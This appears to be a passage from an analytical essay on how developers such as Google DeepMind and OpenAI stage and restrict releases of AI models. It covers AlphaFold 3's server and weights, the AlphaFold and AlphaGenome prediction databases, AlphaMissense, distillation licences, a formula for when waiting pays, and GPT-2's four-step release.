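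Anyone could download the AlphaFold 3 code, at first for non-commercial use only. Google DeepMind later allowed commercial use of the code by switching to the Apache 2.0 licence. The weights remain under separate, much stricter terms. Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* request form requires applicants to give their name, country, work email address and a web page that proves their non-commercial organisation exists. DeepMind decides at its sole discretion, usually within two or three working days. Approved users may not publish the weights. The University of Hong Kong's *AlphaFold 3* instructions require each researcher to apply for and keep a personal copy.

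DeepMind puts a unique identifier in every copy of the weights and records who downloaded it. If a copy appeared on a public website, the company could probably identify who had downloaded it. This improves on an ordinary gated download, where an approved user can pass on the file anonymously. But like a licence, it can only deter leaks, not recover a leaked copy.

DeepMind knows little about who uses the AlphaFold 3 server, but it controls and can see everything they do there. It knows quite well who has received the weights but cannot see what they run, and the server's quota, ligand list and viral filter no longer apply once a researcher has the file. DeepMind was evidently willing to let vetted academics work without the filter six months after introducing it, which is consistent with its view that the model added little risk.

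### Must the code come with the paper?

The critics argue, roughly, that the code must come with the paper, because a published result must be reproducible and a query service does not let others reproduce it.

Few scientists would reject the opening premise, and *Nature*'s own policy, as Johnson quotes it, tells authors to make code available "without undue qualifications". The argument was over exceptions. *Nature*'s editorial implied that if journals insist on code, companies will keep their work to themselves and science will be worse off. That worry is reasonable in general but less convincing for AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind was clearly eager to announce. Johnson suggested that the company could have used a preprint or a blog post until it was ready to share the code. Anshul Kundaje, a geneticist at Stanford University, told the journal that companies owe nobody their code but that the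 AlphaFold 3 paper was "at best a white paper".

Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University, one of the leaders of OpenFold, also saw a double standard, since journals expect academics to hand over their code. If journals do expect this, the critics seem to have the better case, but their case is about what a journal should certify, not what a company must release.

Whether a query service prevents reproduction depends on the claim. The paper's antibody results are the hardest to reproduce through the server. AlphaFold 3 starts each prediction from a random number called a seed, and different seeds give different predictions. For each of 71 complexes of an antibody and its target, Abramson and colleagues ran the model with 1,000 seeds and kept the prediction with the highest confidence score. A server job uses one seed, so repeating the test would take 71,000 jobs. One user would need more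 than 19 years at the original quota, or about six and a half years at 30 jobs a day.

A larger quota would not have let users repeat the published tests on drug-like molecules. The server's ligand list ruled out most of them, and the server ran a different model from the one tested. Abramson and colleagues used PoseBusters, a set of 428 structures of proteins with ligands attached. Their standard model was trained on structures published up to September 2021, which could have included some of the answers, so for this test they trained a separate version on data that stopped in September 2019.

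Outsiders did, however, independently test AlphaFold 3 on ordinary proteins. Elofsson (2025), in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, entered the server in the 2024 round of the blind test that AlphaFold 2 won in 2020. Entrants predict structures that scientists have solved but not yet published. In one respect this is a better check than rerunning the AlphaFold 3 paper's own evaluation, because the answers cannot have been in the training data.

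The AlphaFold 3 server scored 87.1 out of 100 on individual protein domains, against about 85.5 for methods based on AlphaFold 2. On complexes of several molecules, it averaged 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.46 for a standard ColabFold run. But MassiveFold, which runs AlphaFold 2 many more times on each target, did about as well as the server, so users of the older, open model could close much of the gap with more computing. Elofsson could not determine whether more runs would also have improved AlphaFold 3's results, though a later study by the same group found that they do for antibodies.

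Elofsson's account also describes problems with using the server. Some targets exceeded 5,000 tokens, so he cut them into overlapping pieces, predicted each piece and joined them by hand. Of 420 predictions for complexes of several RNA molecules, 309 had chains running through one another, and he resubmitted those jobs until he had enough usable predictions. For the ligand targets, he picked the most similar molecule on the server's list, mainly by its number of carbon atoms, and then laid the real ligand over the prediction. The organisers never officially scored the ligand predictions because he sent them in the wrong file format. Even if they had, predictions for substitute molecules would have been a doubtful test of the original claim.

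So the premise about query services is true of the paper's most commercially interesting claims but not of some others. It also does not cover research into when and why a model fails, which has little to do with checking the paper's main results. AlQuraishi told GEN that many scientists had done this research on AlphaFold 2 but could not do it on AlphaFold 3 without its weights or a faithful copy.

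Even if both premises hold, the conclusion does not quite follow, because the paper's numbers depend on the weights and code alone cannot reproduce them. Code does give an exact account of the method, without the gaps that pseudocode can leave. Johnson would have accepted a release of code without weights, like DeepMind's for AlphaMissense, and argued that others could then rebuild the model slowly while bad actors could not copy it quickly. That would have addressed the complaint about pseudocode, but most of the complaint about verification would have remained, at least until somebody paid for the training.

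In another respect, the conclusion is stronger than it needs to be. *Nature* could have made publication conditional on DeepMind giving reviewers private access to the model, without a quota or a fixed list of ligands. Dunbrack could then have tested the claims before they were published, and Isomorphic would have kept its lead. Private access would not have helped the wider field build on the model, which many signatories wanted just as much. But that benefit of openness has to be weighed against the company's interests in a way that the demand for honest peer review does not.

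Elofsson had to use AlphaFold 3 through a website because the prediction season of the 2024 blind test fell within the six months when outsiders could not install it.

### The models that outsiders rebuilt

Other groups immediately began to rebuild AlphaFold 3. Callaway (2024), *Who will make AlphaFold3 open source?*, covered these efforts in *Nature*'s news pages by early June 2024. The start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 that September, two months before DeepMind published its code. The company reported that Chai-1 placed 77% of the PoseBusters ligands correctly, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed in November with Boltz-1, which companies may also use. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, built another model, Protenix.

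AlQuraishi's group, which had started from the pseudocode, took longer. The OpenFold project launched OpenFold3 on 28 October 2025, almost 18 months after the *Nature* paper, and Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* covered the launch. OpenFold3's licence also allows commercial use. New models of this type are still coming out. The *OpenDDE* entry in Toolome, a directory of AI tools for biology, lists one released in July 2026 under the same permissive terms.

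| | AlphaFold Server | AlphaFold 3 weights | OpenFold3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who may use it? | Anyone with a Google account, for non-commercial work | Researchers at non-commercial organisations whom DeepMind approves | Anyone, including companies |
| Which ligands? | Those on DeepMind's list | Any the user can describe | Any the user can describe |
| How many predictions? | 30 jobs a day | As many as the user's hardware allows | As many as the user's hardware allows |
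| What does the developer learn? | Every job | Who has a copy | Nothing about the use |

DeepMind's restrictions therefore gave Isomorphic an advantage of months rather than years over outsiders who wanted a model of this kind. By 2026 a drug company that the server's terms exclude can run a rebuilt model on its own machines and add its private data. If AlphaFold 3 had been dangerous, the filter on DeepMind's website would also have lost most of its safety value once comparable models were available without one.

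Hosting can still be useful for other systems. AlphaFold 3 was unusually easy to rebuild, because *Nature* published a detailed description of the method and most of the training data came from public archives. A host that kept its method secret, or trained on data nobody else had, could expect to stay ahead for longer, but it would find it harder to publish in a journal.

### Depending on the host

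People who rely on a hosted tool depend on its owner's plans. On 7 August 2026, Randolph reported in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that the company had disbanded the group because AlphaFold had largely done what DeepMind built it to do. Scientists were not alarmed, because researchers elsewhere were already continuing the work, using what DeepMind had released and what others had rebuilt. The news would have been much more worrying if the server had remained the only way to use AlphaFold 3. As recently as June, EMBL-EBI had described the server as in active development, with custom alignments among the planned features.

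Hosts sometimes withdraw scientific tools. In November 2022 Meta released a public demonstration of Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers, and withdrew it three days later after scientists complained that it produced convincing falsehoods. Meta had also published the weights and left them up, so anyone able to run the model could keep studying it, including its failures, but everyone else lost access.

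Users of a hosted tool also depend on its operator in a less visible way, because the operator can change the tool while it stays online. The University of Florida warns users of its computing cluster that AlphaFold 3 may give different results there than on DeepMind's server. Only users with a local copy can keep using the same version.

AlphaFold 3 users now have fairly good alternatives if DeepMind closes its server. Academics with the weights could carry on, and so could anyone able to install one of the rebuilt models. But the people DeepMind made the server for, who have no graphics chip and do not write code, would have to wait for somebody else to host a model, as the ColabFold team did for AlphaFold 2.

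## Public databases of a model's predictions

Developers build prediction databases by precomputation, running the model once on every input in the chosen set, S, before anyone requests a prediction. They store each f(x) under a key that people in the field already use, such as a protein's catalogue number or a position in the genome, so that a computer can find one record among billions almost instantly. They then build pages that display the record in readable form, such as a rotating protein structure or a chart.

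If one prediction takes c units of compute, a hosted tool that answers N requests takes N × c. Precomputing predictions for every input in a set S takes |S| × c, however many people use the results. This can take more compute than a hosted tool, because users may never look up most entries in a very large database. A better reason to cover all of S is that some questions require it. For example, a biologist who wants to know which human proteins resemble a newly found one has to compare it with all of them, and a tool that takes one protein at a time is poorly suited to this.

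### The AlphaFold Database since 2021

DeepMind and EMBL-EBI opened the AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in July 2021 with more than 350,000 predicted structures, including almost every human protein. A year later it held more than 200 million, covering nearly all known proteins. By then, experiments had determined only about 190,000 structures, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026).

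EMBL-EBI helps to host UniProt, the standard catalogue of protein sequences, and two other archives whose data DeepMind had used to train AlphaFold. Janet Thornton, a former director of EMBL-EBI, called this a "virtuous cycle of open data" in *Accessible 3D protein models to accelerate scientific discovery*, because public data trained the model and its predictions went back to the public. She was not a neutral judge, but the partnership had a clear practical benefit, since biologists who already used UniProt could find a predicted structure under the same catalogue number.

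AlphaFold's confidence score for each amino acid, called pLDDT, runs from 0 to 100. Scores above 90 indicate a very reliable position, and users should not read a shape into stretches that score below 50. The database's home page shows a malaria protein with an average score of 85.57, which is good, but a few stretches of the protein could still be unreliable.

DeepMind was right to follow its advisers and keep the low-confidence predictions, because a low score is often informative. As Thornton notes, AlphaFold tends to give low scores to disordered regions, the parts of a protein that have no fixed shape. If DeepMind had removed these predictions, a user who saw a gap could not have told whether the protein was disordered or DeepMind had never run AlphaFold on it.

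DeepMind later used such predictions itself. An early version of AlphaFold 3 predicted neat spirals in regions that should have been disordered. According to Google, the team corrected this by training the new model on structures predicted by AlphaFold 2, which represents disordered regions as a loose tangle.

According to Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI, the database still had a little over 200 million entries in November 2026. Users can separately download the complete protein sets of humans and 47 other important organisms, and the CC BY 4.0 licence allows commercial use. In October the hosts added notes that a text-reading model had extracted from published papers. Users can now click on an amino acid in a predicted structure and find the experiments that studied it.

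Much of the database's recent growth has come from outside groups. It now includes five of their collections: one on the parasites that cause sleeping sickness and leishmaniasis, one on bacteria, and three on viruses, which DeepMind had left out of its own set. AlphaFold 2's weights were public, so other groups could predict the missing structures themselves. A developer's choice of which predictions to publish therefore limits what people can look up only as long as nobody else can run the model.

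### When a lookup can replace the model

A database can replace a model if the developer can list nearly every input users will need and the answer to each is the same for every user. Single proteins fit this description well, and so do single-letter changes to human DNA. Google DeepMind released a database of predictions for these DNA changes, AlphaGenome Atlas, on 8 September 2026.

The model behind it, AlphaGenome, takes up to a million letters of DNA as input. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model predicts thousands of measurements that a laboratory could make on that stretch, such as how actively a cell reads each gene. The predicted effect of a mutation, or variant, is the difference between the model's predictions for the normal sequence and the changed one. These predictions are most useful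 for the 98% of the genome that does not code for proteins. Much of that DNA helps control when genes are active, and biologists understand it far less well than the rest.

The human genome has about 3 billion letters, and each can change into any of three others, which gives 9 billion variants. For each variant, the Atlas has about 27,000 predictions on average, covering different measurements in hundreds of human and mouse cell types and tissues. That makes about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ values. At four bytes each, the usual size of a number in a scientific file, they take up roughly one petabyte (10¹⁵ bytes), more than 30 times the size of the whole AlphaFold database.

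Few laboratories could have produced these values themselves. Google DeepMind's *Exploring the genome with AlphaGenome* advises that the model's API suits jobs of a few thousand predictions and probably not jobs of more than a million. One person's genome differs from the standard reference in several million places, so covering every variant in even a single patient would exceed that. In Scientific American's *New Google DeepMind atlas could transform our understanding of genetic diseases*, Jonathan Sebat, a psychiatric geneticist at the University of California, San Diego, says his laboratory no longer has to compute anything and "literally can just look up everything."

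"Everything" here means single changes. Two single-letter changes can combine in about 4 × 10¹⁹ ways, and storing predictions for all these pairs at the same level of detail would take more than four billion petabytes. Insertions are also too numerous to list. Ten extra letters can form about a million sequences, and each could go in at any of 3 billion places. DeepMind therefore scored only insertions and deletions already recorded in a population database, more than 100 million in total. The Atlas also compares each change with the reference genome, so its predictions do not account for a patient's other variants.

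A database also soon becomes impractical for predictions about proteins that bind to each other. Humans have about 20,000 kinds of protein, which form about 200 million pairs. The AlphaFold database already contains at least that many predictions, so a developer could list all the pairs with effort. But the same proteins form more than 1.3 trillion groups of three, and a single chip making one prediction per minute would need about 2.5 million years to predict them all. Nobody can even list all the small molecules that a chemist might want to test as drugs. Google gave this kind of reason for offering AlphaFold 3 as a server.

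### The AVI score

A doctor with a list of suspicious mutations would get little help from 27,000 numbers, so DeepMind also gives each variant a single AlphaGenome Variant Impact (AVI) score, which a second, much smaller model produces. Switzerland Omics (2026), a genomics organisation, describes in detail how this works.

The small model takes 18 inputs. Ten summarise AlphaGenome's predictions, one for each type of measurement. Four concern damage to proteins, including a rating from AlphaMissense, DeepMind's earlier model for mutations that alter proteins. Two measure how little that position in the genome has changed during evolution, because little change suggests that mutations there tend to do harm. The last two only mark insertions and deletions.

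Let z be the 16 biological inputs for a single-letter change. The raw score is then

s(z) = (w₀ + w(z)) · z + b(z)

The list w₀ holds one fixed weight per input and applies to every variant. A small neural network produces a second list of weights, w(z), and an offset, b(z), for each variant. If a mutation seems likely to disrupt how a gene's message is assembled, for example, the network can give that evidence more weight. DeepMind averages the raw scores of six such models and publishes how much each input contributed to the result, so a user can see why a variant scored highly.

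DeepMind trained the AVI model using a mutation's rarity as a stand-in for harm, rather than doctors' verdicts about which mutations cause disease. People with a seriously harmful mutation tend to have fewer children, so the mutation stays uncommon. Roughly speaking, DeepMind labelled variants "impactful" if fewer than 0.1% of people carry them and "neutral" if they are more common. Some kinds of mutation are rare only because they seldom arise, so DeepMind gave both groups the same mix of DNA letter changes and neighbouring letters. The labels are still rough, since many rare variants are harmless and are rare only because they are recent. But they don't copy the habits of the experts who classify mutations, and they are available in huge numbers.

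Users see a variant's rank, expressed as its AVI, rather than its raw score. If p is the share of single-letter variants with a raw score at least as high, then AVI = −10 × log₁₀ p. An AVI of 10 puts a variant in the top 10%, 20 in the top 1% and 30 in the top 0.1%. An AVI of 20 therefore means only that about 90 million of the 9 billion possible changes rank at least as high. It does not mean that the variant has a 99% chance of causing disease, and most people with one of those changes may be healthy.

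### Tests on patients, volunteers and cells

For the rare-disease test, Laura Covill, Anne O'Donnell-Luria and colleagues at the Broad Institute in Massachusetts studied patients whose illness earlier genetic studies had failed to explain. They used AVI to rank variants that those studies had overlooked. One of the top candidates was in DNM1, a gene linked to a severe form of epilepsy. Cells cut the message copied from a gene into pieces and join some of them, a process called splicing. AlphaGenome predicted that the variant created a false joining point and so made the protein too long.

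The researchers then tested the prediction in the laboratory. They made 796 variants by altering a stretch of 265 letters in and around the site, and measured the splicing of each in five types of cell. On a scale where 1 is perfect, AlphaGenome's splicing predictions scored 0.943 at identifying the variants that disrupted splicing. Two older, more specialised models, SpliceAI and Pangolin, scored 0.940 and 0.939. The experiment is good evidence that the prediction was right, but it doesn't show that researchers needed AlphaGenome to make it. The Atlas helped by ranking every kind of variant together, so nobody had to guess in advance that splicing was the problem.

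The second test used UK Biobank, a store of genetic and health data from British volunteers. Gareth Hawkes of the University of Exeter looked outside genes for rare variants that change the amount of a protein in the blood. The data covered 2,028 proteins in up to 54,189 people. Too few people carry any one rare variant to show a clear effect, so geneticists test variants in groups, usually all those in one region. If most variants in a group have no effect, they obscure the effects of the few that do. Hawkes used the Atlas to keep only the variants in the top 1% for predicted impact and then ran standard statistical tests on the smaller groups.

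The region next to the gene PLA2G7 shows how much this can help. It had 526 rare variants, and testing them all together gave a p-value of 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, which was not small enough for a study that ran so many tests. An older score called JARVIS cut the group to 33 variants and the p-value to 3.6 × 10⁻¹¹. AVI cut the group to four, with a p-value of 1.7 × 10⁻¹³, and people with those variants had much less of the protein in their blood. Across the study, filtering with the Atlas produced 22% more independent findings of this kind. Hawkes also applied the method to body mass index and found 19 regions of the genome worth further study.

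Switzerland Omics likes this analysis but notes its limits. A stronger association suggests that the filter kept more of the variants that matter. It doesn't confirm that any one of them works as AlphaGenome predicts, or even that AlphaGenome is responsible for the stronger association, because AVI also uses evolutionary data. More direct evidence comes from laboratory screens that edit a gene in hundreds of ways and measure each result. AVI agreed best with the measurements in eight of ten such screens that DeepMind had kept out of training.

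These screens cover a very small part of the genome. Switzerland Omics would like DeepMind and its partners to pick variants whose effects are unknown, record the predictions, then measure the effects in cells. That seems a fair request, given that DeepMind has published 9 billion predictions. Scientific American describes the Atlas as "far less accurate" than the AlphaFold database, and Žiga Avsec, who leads DeepMind's genomics work, presents it as a starting point for research.

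### Who may use the Atlas

Academic researchers can use the Atlas for free through a website that requires no programming. Programs can query it through the AlphaGenome API, and it also works as an add-on to Antigravity, Google's tool for AI agents. Pushmeet Kohli told reporters that any researcher in the world could now access a full map of human genetic variation "by simply opening a browser".

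Researchers at drug companies can also view the predictions in a browser, but the terms don't let them use what they find. At the launch, DeepMind said that commercial access would come "soon" through Google Cloud, but it had not published a price (The Next Web, *Google's map of every possible DNA typo could speed up rare disease*, 2026). Even Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company, will need a commercial licence, according to Kahn's *Google DeepMind publishes AI-powered predictions for the effect of all 9 billion* (2026). By November, Google DeepMind's *FAQs* directed companies to the AlphaGenome model on Google Cloud or to an email address. The AlphaFold database has much looser terms, since anyone may use its structures commercially if they give credit.

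The terms also forbid using the scores for clinical decisions. This is reasonable because nobody has validated the predictions for medical use, but it is slightly inconsistent with a launch that featured a solved case of childhood epilepsy. A hospital geneticist can treat a high score as a lead but has to confirm it by other means before making a diagnosis.

Users can download only a small part of the Atlas. Switzerland Omics lists three files:

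- the AVI scores, at 88.5 gigabytes
- AlphaGenome's splicing scores, at 20.6 gigabytes
- the contribution of each input to each AVI score, at 283.9 gigabytes

Together they total 393 gigabytes, about 0.04% of the petabyte, and fit on a portable drive. A laboratory that has them can score a patient's whole genome without sending anything to Google, which matters when the data are private.

The rest of the Atlas stays on Google's machines, so Google could withdraw it, restrict it to paying customers or record who looks up what. Google therefore has the same controls over most of the Atlas as it would over a hosted tool, but it can't recall the summary files. By contrast, anyone with enough storage can copy the whole AlphaFold database.

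### How a database ages

A database keeps the predictions of the model that made it until somebody pays to run a better one. DeepMind released a successor model on 11 November 2026, when the Atlas was only two months old. *AlphaGenome 2* (Gayoso, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) introduces the model and reports one test of finding variants that change a gene's activity in a particular type of cell. With the models set so that 90% of their picks were correct, the new model found twice as many of these variants as the older methods, including a specially tuned version of the first AlphaGenome.

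Google DeepMind now recommends AlphaGenome 2 for new analyses, but the Atlas contains the first model's predictions. The AlphaGenome 2 scores released so far cover only 7 million common variants, less than 0.1% of the Atlas's coverage. Someone who wants the best available prediction for a rare variant therefore has to run a model instead of looking the prediction up.

A full update may not be possible, because the new model takes a different kind of input. Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues explain in *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states* that users give the model a DNA sequence and a tissue, cell type or cell state. Users can also supply gene-activity data from up to 256 of their own cells and get predictions for cells in that state. DeepMind could precompute results for a standard list of cell types, but not for cells that laboratories have yet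 to measure.

Old predictions are still useful because the first model scores a variant in all tissues at once, without requiring the user to choose one, and because scientists need stable numbers to repeat a published analysis.

### AlphaMissense: public answers from a private model

In 2023 DeepMind released AlphaMissense, a model that rates missense variants, the single-letter DNA changes that swap one amino acid in a protein for another. DeepMind published ratings for all 71 million possible missense variants in humans and classed 89% of them as likely harmless or likely to cause disease. It also published ratings for all 216 million possible single amino acid swaps in human proteins. It released the model's code but withheld the weights on safety grounds.

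DeepMind published hundreds of millions of the model's predictions but kept the weights, which looks odd at first. It is not obvious why the company would publish the predictions if the model was dangerous, or what it protected by keeping the weights if the predictions were harmless.

DeepMind published the predictions doctors most needed, which cover single amino acid swaps in human proteins. It withheld the model's weights because it was worried about the other predictions they would allow. With the weights, people could run the model on any protein, including those from viruses and bacteria, and on proteins with several changes at once. Predicting which changes a protein tolerates is useful for understanding disease, but in principle it could also help someone alter a pathogen. The published predictions for human proteins are of little use for that.

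A developer can leave hazardous material out of a public database of predictions, much as it can exclude such material from training data. This works only if the model's weights stay private. DeepMind left viruses out of the AlphaFold database, but other groups used the public model to predict the missing structures. They could not do the same for AlphaMissense because DeepMind did not release its weights.

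It is less clear how much protection came from withholding AlphaMissense's weights. As with AlphaFold 2, a laboratory that could pay for the training could rebuild the model. It could start from AlphaFold's public weights, because AlphaMissense is an adaptation of AlphaFold. Open models that could rate mutations in any protein also existed before 2023, although AlphaMissense was more accurate on human variants.

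The restriction also kept plant breeders and vets with no bad intentions from getting ratings for the species they work on, and virologists from learning which mutations to watch for. DeepMind could have served some of them while keeping the weights private, either by publishing ratings for crops and farm animals or by running a hosted tool that accepted only approved species. Precomputing ratings for human proteins alone was the simplest choice, and it is easier to defend as a first stage than as a permanent arrangement.

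### Training other models on published outputs

Published predictions can also reveal part of the model that made them, because others can train a new model to reproduce them, a technique called distillation. AlphaMissense's public ratings provide 216 million pairs of inputs and outputs that could be used for this training.

A copy trained on those pairs would learn most about human proteins, for which the predictions are already public. To get around DeepMind's restriction, it would also have to work on proteins unlike those it had seen. It might partly succeed, because all living things share many families of proteins, but its errors would probably grow with distance from the human examples. A narrow S therefore protects a private model by limiting what people can look up and by making a copy less reliable outside S. This protection shrinks as the developer adds more species to the database.

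Most training on published outputs serves purposes other than copying the original model. OpenFold used predicted structures to make up for a shortage of experimental ones, and AlphaFold 3 learned how to represent disordered regions from AlphaFold 2's predictions. AVI uses AlphaMissense's scores as one of its inputs. Scientists have long built new scoring methods by combining the published scores of older ones.

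Developers' licences treat this kind of reuse very differently:

| Outputs of | Commercial use | Training other models on them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaFold Database | Allowed, with credit | Allowed |
| AlphaFold Server | Forbidden | Forbidden for similar models |
| AlphaGenome API, June 2025 | Forbidden | Forbidden for similar models |
| AlphaGenome API and Atlas, November 2026 | Forbidden without a commercial arrangement | Forbidden |
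| InstaDeep's models | Needs a separate licence | Copies allowed if non-commercial and open under the same licence |

Google DeepMind has tightened its terms for AlphaGenome. Its *AlphaGenome API Additional Terms of Service* (2025) originally prohibited using the API's outputs to train a model only if that model predicted the effects of genetic variants in a similar way. The current wording, in Google DeepMind's answers to users, prohibits training any machine-learning model on the API's outputs or the Atlas scores.

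Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025), which apply to people who download the model's weights, also restrict distillation. They count a model as a derivative if someone made it by transferring patterns from AlphaGenome's outputs so that it performs similarly. The definition covers training on synthetic data that AlphaGenome generated. A distilled copy therefore carries the same restrictions as the original, including the ban on commercial use, even though it contains none of the original's weights.

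As a compromise, InstaDeep, an AI company that also makes biological models, has a licence that lets people distil its models if the result is for non-commercial purposes and they release it openly on the same terms. This prevents competitors from turning free outputs into a product but lets academics build on them. The licence would be a poor safety measure because it requires anyone who distils a model to publish the copy.

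All of these rules are hard to enforce. If Google ends a user's access to the API for breaking the terms, the user has to delete the outputs and make everyone else who received them, except scientific journals, do the same. But a model trained on the scores doesn't store them in a recognisable form, and the company that trained it may never publish it. As with licences on weights, the terms mainly restrain people who want to obey the law.

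The broad ban on training also seems motivated more by business than by safety. DeepMind lets academics download AlphaGenome's weights, so it can't be very worried about how they would use them. Yet under the November wording, an academic group would need DeepMind's permission to train a better version of AVI on Atlas scores and the group's own data. DeepMind built AVI in much the same way, by combining its own predictions with other people's public data on evolution and population genetics. In 2021, Thornton praised a cycle in which public data produced predictions that anyone could build on. That cycle is much less open for the Atlas.

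## The order and timing of stages

DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's weights a week before it opened the database. With AlphaGenome, researchers could query the model for seven months before they could download it, and the database came last. Every gap between steps makes somebody wait for something useful, so it is justified only if people use the time to make the next step safer.

### What a stage is for

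A developer can use a stage to learn about a system's flaws and how people misuse it, fix the problems found, or give defenders time to prepare. Solaiman likewise describes the time between stages as a period for monitoring malicious users and researching possible harms. This period has no standard length. Solaiman notes that serious research on a system's social effects generally takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years.

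A stage can serve this purpose only if somebody learns or does something during it and the developer can still refuse the next step. The delay adds no safety if a company fixes its release dates in advance and keeps to them whatever it finds, or if it gives a few people early access and never asks them what went wrong.

The main reason to leave irreversible steps until last is that developers need to be able to refuse to take them. A developer that finds a serious flaw in a hosted tool can still cancel its plan to publish the weights.

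What a developer learns from a staged release depends on who gets early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends outside audits during a staged release and suggests that a neutral "staged release board" could choose the early users. Such a board could pick testers who cover a wider range of uses, and they could report unflattering results without worrying that the developer would exclude them next time. This would probably reveal more problems, but the developer could still ignore them, because a board that only chooses testers cannot stop a release.

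### When waiting pays

A simple inequality captures the trade-off. It is only an illustration, since nobody can measure most of the quantities in it. Let p be the chance that the stage reveals a serious problem, and L the loss that the developer then avoids by fixing the problem or stopping. Let q be the chance that an equivalent system is public anyway, in which case holding this one back prevents nothing. Let B be the benefit that people forgo each month, and T the number of months. Waiting pays if

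p(1 − q)L > BT

Suppose p = 0.1, L = 100, B = 1 and T = 6, so the problem would do as much harm as 100 months of access would do good. If no equivalent system is public (q = 0), waiting gains 10 and loses 6, so the developer should wait. If q = 0.5, waiting gains 5 and loses 6, so the developer should release now. The break-even point is q = 0.4.

If nobody is looking for problems, p is close to zero. If the developer will go ahead whatever it finds, L is zero because waiting avoids no loss. In both cases, waiting has a downside and little or no benefit.

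The formula treats the length of the stage as fixed, but a developer can decide each month whether to continue. Testers probably find the most obvious problems early, so each extra month adds less to p. Another month is worthwhile only if the increase in p, multiplied by (1 − q)L, is greater than B. With L = 100 and q = 0, the month would have to raise the chance of finding the problem by more than one percentage point. The value of waiting also tends to fall over time because q tends to rise as other groups catch up.

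Opening a hosted tool too early causes harm only until the developer shuts it down. Nobody can recall published weights, so releasing them too early causes more harm. The same suspicion of danger can therefore justify a longer wait before publishing weights than before opening a tool.

The formula also counts only the problems that a stage reveals. Defenders can gain from a delay that reveals nothing new, if they already know what is coming and use the time to prepare. Including this gain would add a term to the left-hand side.

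B should be the difference between the full release and whatever people already have. If they have a slightly weaker version, B may be small. The developer decides when to release, but users lose B during the wait. The developer may even profit from waiting, by selling access or keeping its lead over competitors. It can therefore have good business reasons to go against the formula, whether the formula favours release or waiting.

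Small changes in the guesses can reverse the answer. With q = 0.5, raising L from 100 to 130 makes waiting the better choice again, by 6.5 to 6. The formula is more useful for getting a developer to state what it expects to find and what others can already do than for calculating a release date.

### GPT-2 in four steps

GPT-2 was a language model that continued whatever text a user gave it, often fluently enough to pass for a person's writing. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text, so it released four sizes of the model over nine months. A model's size is the number of its weights, also called parameters.

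| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What came with the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | 124 million | A paper, but not the training data |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from larger models, and a basic detector of GPT-2's text |
| August | 774 million | A report on the first six months, and a legal agreement for sharing models with partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector |

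*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models (2019)*, OpenAI's report, explains that the intervals between releases gave the company time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. In August, OpenAI said it planned to release the largest model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change this. The company could therefore still withhold the largest model, in principle, but it did not say what findings would lead it to do so.

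By then OpenAI had given four universities and institutes access to the unreleased model as well as the new one. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the model's writing. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain reported in *Foreign Affairs* that in one experiment, 72% of a group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked some of the samples from the model's output, as a propaganda team would, so the result measures the model and an editor working together.

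Researchers at Cornell later had readers rate the credibility of three sizes of GPT-2 out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Roughly doubling the size added 0.65 points the first time and only 0.19 the second. OpenAI said the small final gain made it more inclined to release the full model. This is the clearest case of a measurement affecting a decision about GPT-2, though a credibility score measures only part of the danger. A larger model might also produce fewer unusable drafts, which would save a propagandist time even if its best articles were no more convincing.

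The results on detection were less reassuring. In August, OpenAI estimated that a practical detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, while existing methods reached only the low to mid-90s. In November, its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text. To see why that is too low, suppose 100 of 10,000 articles are synthetic and a detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It flags 95 synthetic articles, but it also flags 495 of the 9,900 that people wrote, so more than four in five flagged articles are human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, only about one in eleven would be.

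OpenAI released the full model in November without the much better detection it had called for in August, which suggests that detection was never a condition for release. But OpenAI said that publishing the model would help people detect its output, because it had found that detectors became more accurate and robust when they trained on text from larger models. It also admitted that publishing the detector would help some people evade it.

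Researchers could do some of this work without the weights, because OpenAI had already published sample outputs in May. But a fixed set of samples, like a prediction database, covers only what the developer chose to run. Fine-tuning GPT-2 made its text harder to detect, and nobody can publish samples in advance from every version that other people might train.

Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, another of OpenAI's partners, fine-tuned GPT-2 on four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and got models that could write propaganda for each. This showed that extremists could misuse GPT-2, but OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse, only some discussion of using it for spam and phishing.

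OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. It had released GPT-2 as weights at every stage, so it had no record of what people did with the smaller models. A hosted stage would have taught it much more about misuse.

### The copy that came first

While OpenAI waited, other groups built similar models. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and NVIDIA had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. Some developers also limited their releases. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI kept the large versions of their model GROVER private, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its text generator.

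Restraint of this kind is fragile, because it takes only one group to end it. If n groups can each build a system, and each has an independent chance r of publishing it during the stage, then

q = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If five groups each have an independent one-in-five chance of publishing, the probability q that at least one publishes is about 0.67, so publication is more likely than not even if every group is fairly cautious.

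In August, OpenAI noted that nobody had yet published a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Before the November release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, trained their own version and put the weights online, along with a notebook that let anyone try it in a browser. Their paper with colleagues, *OpenGPT-2*, argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being difficult to replicate.

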